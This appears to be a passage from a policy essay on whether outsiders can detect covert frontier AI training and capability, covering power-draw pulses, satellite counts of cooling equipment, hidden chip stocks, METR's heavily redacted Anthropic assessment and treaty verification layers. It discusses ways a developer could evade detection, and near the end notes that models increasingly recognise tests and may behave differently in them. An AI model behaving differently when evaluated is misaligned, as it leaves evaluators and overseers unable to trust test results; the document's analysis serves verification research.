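Rapid variation in power draw is the one emission that might identify training. In most large training runs, the chips work in step. Each processes its own share of the data, then they all exchange results, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. A chip can draw nearly its full power while it calculates and little more than its idle power while it waits, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia and had measurements from real training runs.

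When an H100 chip pauses, its power draw falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). The chip draws at most 700 watts, so if 50,000 of them pause together, demand can fall by 28 megawatts and then jump back. Choukse and colleagues found that the swings in one large run were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. They worry about this range because long power lines and neighbouring generators naturally oscillate at those frequencies. A load that pulses at the same frequency can build up an oscillation, as small pushes do with a child's swing. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation with power swings of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when the plant was disconnected.

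A data centre that answers users' questions handles many unrelated requests, so its chips should not all pause at once. A strong, regular pulse is therefore decent evidence of training, although fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can cause one too. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that grid monitors have linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 cycles a second, on top of the slow ones.

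These changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the same grid, as NVIDIA explains on its developer site. An outsider could in principle record them without the owner's consent, but would need an instrument on that grid and a way to distinguish one site's effect from that of everything else connected to it. The instrument would record nothing from a site that makes its own power.

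The owner can also remove the pulse. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that gives the chips pointless multiplications to do whenever their activity drops, and it slowed training by less than 5 per cent. Software of this kind completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack of chips, so that when the chips' power use drops suddenly, the power drawn from the grid would change gradually over tens of seconds.

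None of these engineers was trying to keep a secret. They wanted to protect generators and satisfy utilities, some of which limit how fast a customer's demand may change. So the best physical evidence of training is disappearing for reasons that have nothing to do with concealment, and a steady load will tell an observer very little. (Firefly does leave one trace, since the pointless multiplications produce extra heat.)

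### Buildings and cooling equipment

The cooling equipment is mostly outdoors, where anyone can count it in satellite images. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and lower-resolution images are free. At $15 per square kilometre, one set of images covering all of China would cost about $140 million, which a large government could afford even if it had no satellites of its own.

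Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse has a similar roof but usually only lorries around it. To estimate the power, the analysts work out how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Then they calculate

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

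The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven visible cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their calculated total cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI has been able to check its cooling capacity estimates against the true figure in only two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. It is less sure of its estimates of computing power, which it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. A site estimated at 200 megawatts would then probably have between 140 and 280. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The analysts at first mistook the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far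 too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### Horinger from above

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method because the operator publishes much less than an American company would. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site from October 2023, when the land was cleared. A June 2025 image showed coloured smears on some of the first building's cooling tower fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured edges, and the analysts concluded that the building was operating. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above the same building's towers. A second building had towers but no vapour, and a crane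 still stood over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front, and in August a third building was running.

Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site has 170 megawatts of power and chips that can do as many operations a second as 81,000 H100s. It based this on the cooling equipment, company statements and the chips that Huawei had available. In a November 2026 report, it estimated that Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but the site has 18 per cent of the power. Its chips are less efficient, so it uses about two and a half times as much electricity per operation.

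An observer who could see only the power would not know this. If he assumed that Horinger had the same chips as Colossus 2, he would estimate its capacity at about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. At a fifth of peak speed, as assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about a year on all of Horinger and about 25 days on all of Colossus 2. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing hardware, argued in 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number and type of chips. The Federation accepts this in its report but defends the pictures as a check on what companies announce. It compared announcements with images of xAI's Memphis site and a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, and found discrepancies at both.

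Pictures are even worse at showing what the chips are doing. The fans turn the same way whether the heat comes from training, answering users or forecasting the weather. A large site may also do several jobs at once for different customers. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at another Inner Mongolian site, of 221 megawatts, as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The evidence that the campus is intended for language models and training-related work is the operator's own description.

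Slow construction helps observers. Horinger took 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working building, so a satellite that missed it one week could photograph it the next. Archived images also let analysts who start to suspect a site in 2026 see what stood there in 2023, whereas air samples that weren't collected in early 1947 could not be collected later.

### How likely is a secret site to be found?

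Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, and then looks for the building. For example, it found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, by searching pictures of the county after the *New York Times* had reported that they were there. A government that wanted to hide a site would not provide such leads, so the 46 per cent figure does not measure the chance of discovering a secret site. Most of the missing 54 per cent is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and has a small staff compared with an intelligence agency.

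Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, is still mostly detectable if its owner makes no effort to hide it. Below that size, the chances of detection fall sharply because the cooling equipment looks like that of many ordinary buildings. Training Llama 3.1 on GB200 chips would have needed 12 megawatts, so a training run that counted as very large in 2024 is already close to this limit.

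There is little evidence for this limit. It comes mainly from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on this one analysis, and that agencies with secret methods might do better. A program could also mistake other buildings for data centres. A search of a whole country would cover perhaps a million large buildings, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms. AFOAT-1 had 111 false alarms before Joe-1, but its chemists could test each one in a laboratory without Soviet cooperation. To check a suspected data centre, somebody would have to visit it, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says satellite and infrared pictures will probably be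 most useful in combination with inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Spreading the chips over many places would further weaken the visible traces. They use production figures rather than emissions to estimate the maximum number of chips that could be hidden in total. Of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten assume investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

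The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more specific estimate for Plan A, its 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to restrict AI. The estimate, quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 per cent confidence interval and assumes that both governments do their part competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the share of existing chips that investigators could track down at 98.5 per cent. Most would be in data centres too big to hide, and investigators would trace the others through manufacturers' customer records.

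Applied to the 20.2 million chips, the range gives about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. If these were all H100s, 280,000 would be almost enough to complete the run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, while 20,000 would take about four years. The group admits substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about secret projects. The estimate also depends on sales records and cooperation under a treaty, so it would be too optimistic for a world with neither.

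All these figures concern hidden hardware. A developer could also train a secret model in a known data centre, and satellite images would show the same cooling fans running as on any other day.

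## Whether an AI model's capability shows from outside

A government that photographs a rival's data centre learns roughly how much computing the owner can do, but it would rather know how capable the resulting models are. Similarly, the Americans in 1949 cared more about whether the Soviets had a bomb than about the size of their factories. The Joe-1 explosion showed the Soviets that their bomb worked and also sent the evidence abroad. An AI counterpart would be an event that a developer cannot avoid when testing or using a model, and that always leaves a trace outsiders can collect.

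The argument that no such event exists has four premises:

1. A developer can find out what a model can do by running it on the developer's own computers.
2. From outside, these tests look like any other computing.
3. The developer can benefit from the model without releasing it.
4. The test results, and the work the model does, can stay inside the organisation.

If all four hold, a developer can train, test and use a powerful model without anything happening that outsiders must notice.

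### Private tests and private use

Developers measure a model with benchmarks, sets of tasks whose answers somebody can check. This takes very little computing. Suppose a model uses a trillion of its adjustable numbers, at two operations each, for every token (a fragment of a word) that it writes. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks, with a million tokens written for each, then takes

2 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²¹ operations

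The test would use two millionths as many operations as a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Chips work less efficiently when a model writes than when it trains, but even if the test used a hundred times more energy per operation, it would need 0.02 per cent of the training run's energy.

Nearly all the energy therefore goes into training, before anyone knows how good the finished model is. In this respect a training run is more like operating a plutonium reactor than testing a bomb. The run produces the model, and the owner finds out later, with little outward sign, what the model can do.

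Some abilities are harder to test in private than others. A developer who wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended foreign network may have to try it on a real one, and the victim might notice. Testing a model's ability in mathematics, programming or AI research doesn't require attacking anyone.

Developers also use their models internally before outsiders get them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, according to its *When AI builds itself*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic staff say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Such self-estimates may be much too high, but even a far smaller gain would be a large benefit from models the public cannot use.

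### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much outsiders can learn about a developer's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic gave METR inside access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

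METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these tasks reflects more general ability.

The published evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Someone with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had hardly changed or that it had nearly tripled.

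METR had more evidence than it could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a normal commercial concern and not a sign that it was hiding a danger.

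The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to judge a model's capability from the size of its training run. It also included details of what might slow the research down. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, writes that Anthropic also redacted the reasons for this conclusion.

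*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capability and safety work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

An earlier document shows that what outsiders learn can depend on the owner's wording. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of the report as more hesitant. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was consistent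 with the central estimate, but a reader could not tell whether it meant 1.97 or 1.3.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

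The assessment also gave outsiders some information about Anthropic's unreleased models, but only because the company had supplied their benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that anyone looking only at the public models could have argued that one model, Mythos, was an unusual jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models' scores contradict that reading. They raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

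The change is small and well inside the margin of error, so the public information was not badly misleading. But outsiders could not have obtained the new scores by measuring the models themselves. The assessment surprised even well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

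Mowshowitz thinks they should have known better, because company insiders had been saying publicly that progress was very fast. He turned out to be right about the direction. But companies also have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, and outsiders have little to check such statements against.

### What a release reveals

Most developers want to sell their models, and a rival's intelligence service can test a released model like any other customer and learn much that the developer might prefer to keep private. But the developer chooses when to release the model. If progress really is twice as fast as it was, holding a model back for six months hides about as much progress as used to take a year. A government project without customers would have no commercial reason to release anything.

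Heavy internal use of a model might eventually show in its results, such as a sudden run of better chips, weapons or scientific discoveries, but these would be ambiguous evidence. METR had interviews and internal data and still called its estimate of AI's share in the acceleration substantially uncertain. Someone who saw only the products would find it much harder to tell whether a new model, a larger budget or better staff had caused the improvement.

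### Why compute is becoming a poorer guide

A very large training run also needs a site that satellites can usually photograph, which is the strongest physical objection to the four premises. But the site limits how much compute a developer has, and a model's capability also depends on how well the developer uses it.

Cotra describes better training methods as "compute multipliers", a term she takes from Anthropic. A multiplier of ten means that a developer gets as much from one chip as it used to get from ten. Capability then depends on

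effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

An observer who counts cooling units can estimate only the training compute. When both factors grow exponentially, their growth rates add up. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and m that of the multiplier. If total progress doubles in speed while compute grows as before, the multiplier must grow x times as fast, where

c + x × m = 2 × (c + m), so x = 2 + c/m

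Cotra puts x at roughly 2.5 to 3, so c was between half of m and all of it. On those figures, growth in compute used to account for a third to a half of the growth in effective compute, and now accounts for a sixth to a quarter. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which supports one of the calculation's assumptions. The rest of the calculation depends on Cotra's assumptions, because Anthropic redacted the measured values.

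Better methods also make any given level of capability easier to hide as time passes. Suppose that, on top of the yearly 1.6-fold gain in chips' work per watt, the compute needed for a certain capability falls to a third each year. A training run that needs 400 megawatts today would then need, after t years,

P = 400 / (1.6 × 3)^t megawatts

The power draw drops below 10 megawatts, where satellite pictures become much less useful, after about two years and four months. With better chips alone, this would take eight years. If the methods improved 2.5 times as fast, the factor of 3 would become 3^2.5, or about 16, and the drop would take only 14 months.

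The factor of 3 is an assumption, and the result probably makes hiding look easier than it is. According to research cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), several of the most important improvements benefit small and large training runs differently. A method that cuts a giant run's compute by two thirds might therefore save a small run much less. The hidden project would also only reach a capability that others had reached some time earlier.

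Finding new methods takes much less computing than using them in a large model. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight of these chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish the work in less than four days and draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car.

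Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But researchers do need bigger experiments later, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large models. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing power holds back research at the leading companies. If the shortage holds them back a lot, satellite pictures will remain useful for longer.

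### What people can reveal

The premise that everything can stay inside the organisation is the most doubtful of the four, because any project involves people who might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from Scher's institute, lists researchers, operators, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians among those who help to set up and run a data centre. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding a covert project.

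The number of people makes a large difference. If each of n people independently has a chance p of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person on a project independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, a project of 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of exposure each year, and a project of 50 has a 5 per cent chance. In practice, people do not decide independently, because a government can select loyal staff and frighten all of them at once.

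Rewards could make people more likely to talk. Scher cites an American financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

But secret projects may eventually need fewer people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI. He expects AI systems to do a growing share of their work, and perhaps eventually all of it. Once that happens, a secret project will need chips but hardly any researchers, and intelligence services will have fewer people to recruit.

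Unlike fallout, a leak depends on someone deciding to talk, and the model's owner can influence that decision with money, loyalty or fear. The recipient also has to judge whether the source is honest and understood what they saw. Western analysts had good documents on the Bitterfeld calcium but still trusted their old ore figures. The dust from Joe-1 needed expert interpretation too, but no Soviet citizen had to take a risk for the United States to collect it.

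Theft could provide better evidence than a witness. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies them gives his government the model itself. Its scientists could then test the model however they liked and learn more about it than anyone could learn about a bomb from its debris. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state. This is a serious objection to the idea that capability can stay secret, but theft requires knowing where to break in and succeeding, whereas Air Force crews over the Pacific collected Soviet debris without knowing that there had been a test.

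### Deterrence that depends on watching

One proposal depends heavily on whether rivals can observe each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would allow another to dominate the world through AI. If one state came close, others would sabotage its project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Fear of this should deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it describes the situation the major powers are already in.

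A state can respond only to a project it has noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival AI projects among the "wicked" problems, which lack a clear definition or a purely technical solution. They also recommend transparency into data centres.

The proposal seems most convincing for a project that depends on a few enormous sites, because a rival can find and threaten those without knowing exactly what the models can do. It is weaker if most progress comes from better methods. A government that judged by the size of buildings might attack a site used only to answer customers' questions and overlook a smaller one with a better model. Faster progress would make such mistakes more likely by leaving less time to check.

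Scher is more pessimistic about detection. He thinks AI research is harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that sabotage requires finding only the large project that would use the results, not every small experiment. So the disagreement depends largely on whether a dangerous model will always need a large site. The leading models of 2025 probably did need one, but falling compute requirements make this less certain for future models.

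### Evidence created by agreement

A government that cannot collect evidence on its own could ask its rival to produce some. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, describes how this might work. Each country would declare its large-scale uses of AI chips. Inspectors would check that the declared models came from the declared work and had the properties the agreement required. They would also look for undeclared work, in known data centres and in hidden ones.

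Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Someone in the supply chain may have tampered with them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
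| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the computing a site could have done with what it declared | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

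Inspectors could check a developer's declaration about a training run by repeating randomly chosen segments of the run on computers that both sides trust. If the developer has falsified 300 segments and the inspectors repeat 1 per cent of all segments, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

Inspectors cannot find work that the developer left out by repeating the declared work, but they might find it with a power meter. If a site ran at full power for 100 days and its declared work needed only 80, the inspectors would ask what the chips did for the other 20.

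All of this evidence depends on the owner's cooperation. The records come from chips that somebody has declared or found, and the owner can stop providing them. AFOAT-1 needed no Soviet declaration, and a dispute with Moscow could not have cut off its access to Soviet debris. METR's work at Anthropic was a small, voluntary example of evidence gathered by agreement, and it had this weakness because the company controlled both access and publication.

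A treaty could reduce this dependence on goodwill by counting a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors already do. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and gives members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the inspected country may not refuse. No country has used this right, Scher notes, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government with something to hide.

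Scher also cites the nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START, which forbade the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. Such a rule is closer to the situation in 1949, because the trace already exists and the owner only promises not to hide it. A similar rule for AI might forbid governments from putting data centres underground or disguising their cooling equipment.

Cooperation can also reveal things that no trace could. The dust from Joe-1 did not show how many more bombs the Soviets could make, whereas a complete record of a country's training runs would show how many models it had produced. With access to the models, inspectors could measure capability directly. Scher suggests that an improvement in a model without any permitted reason would be a sign of forbidden research.

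Such tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails a problem might solve it with different instructions or further training. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them. Scher therefore regards a test result as a reason to investigate further, not as definitive evidence.

Some of the layers could be in place soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need little preparation, could be ready in less than a year. Checks that depend on chips, taps and sensors will take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

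Their plan also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would miss the small experiments behind many new methods. Scher proposes to catch the results later. A secret group that found a better method on a few chips would want to use it in a large data centre, where inspectors reviewing the training code could notice an undeclared method. This would not help if the group had its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.
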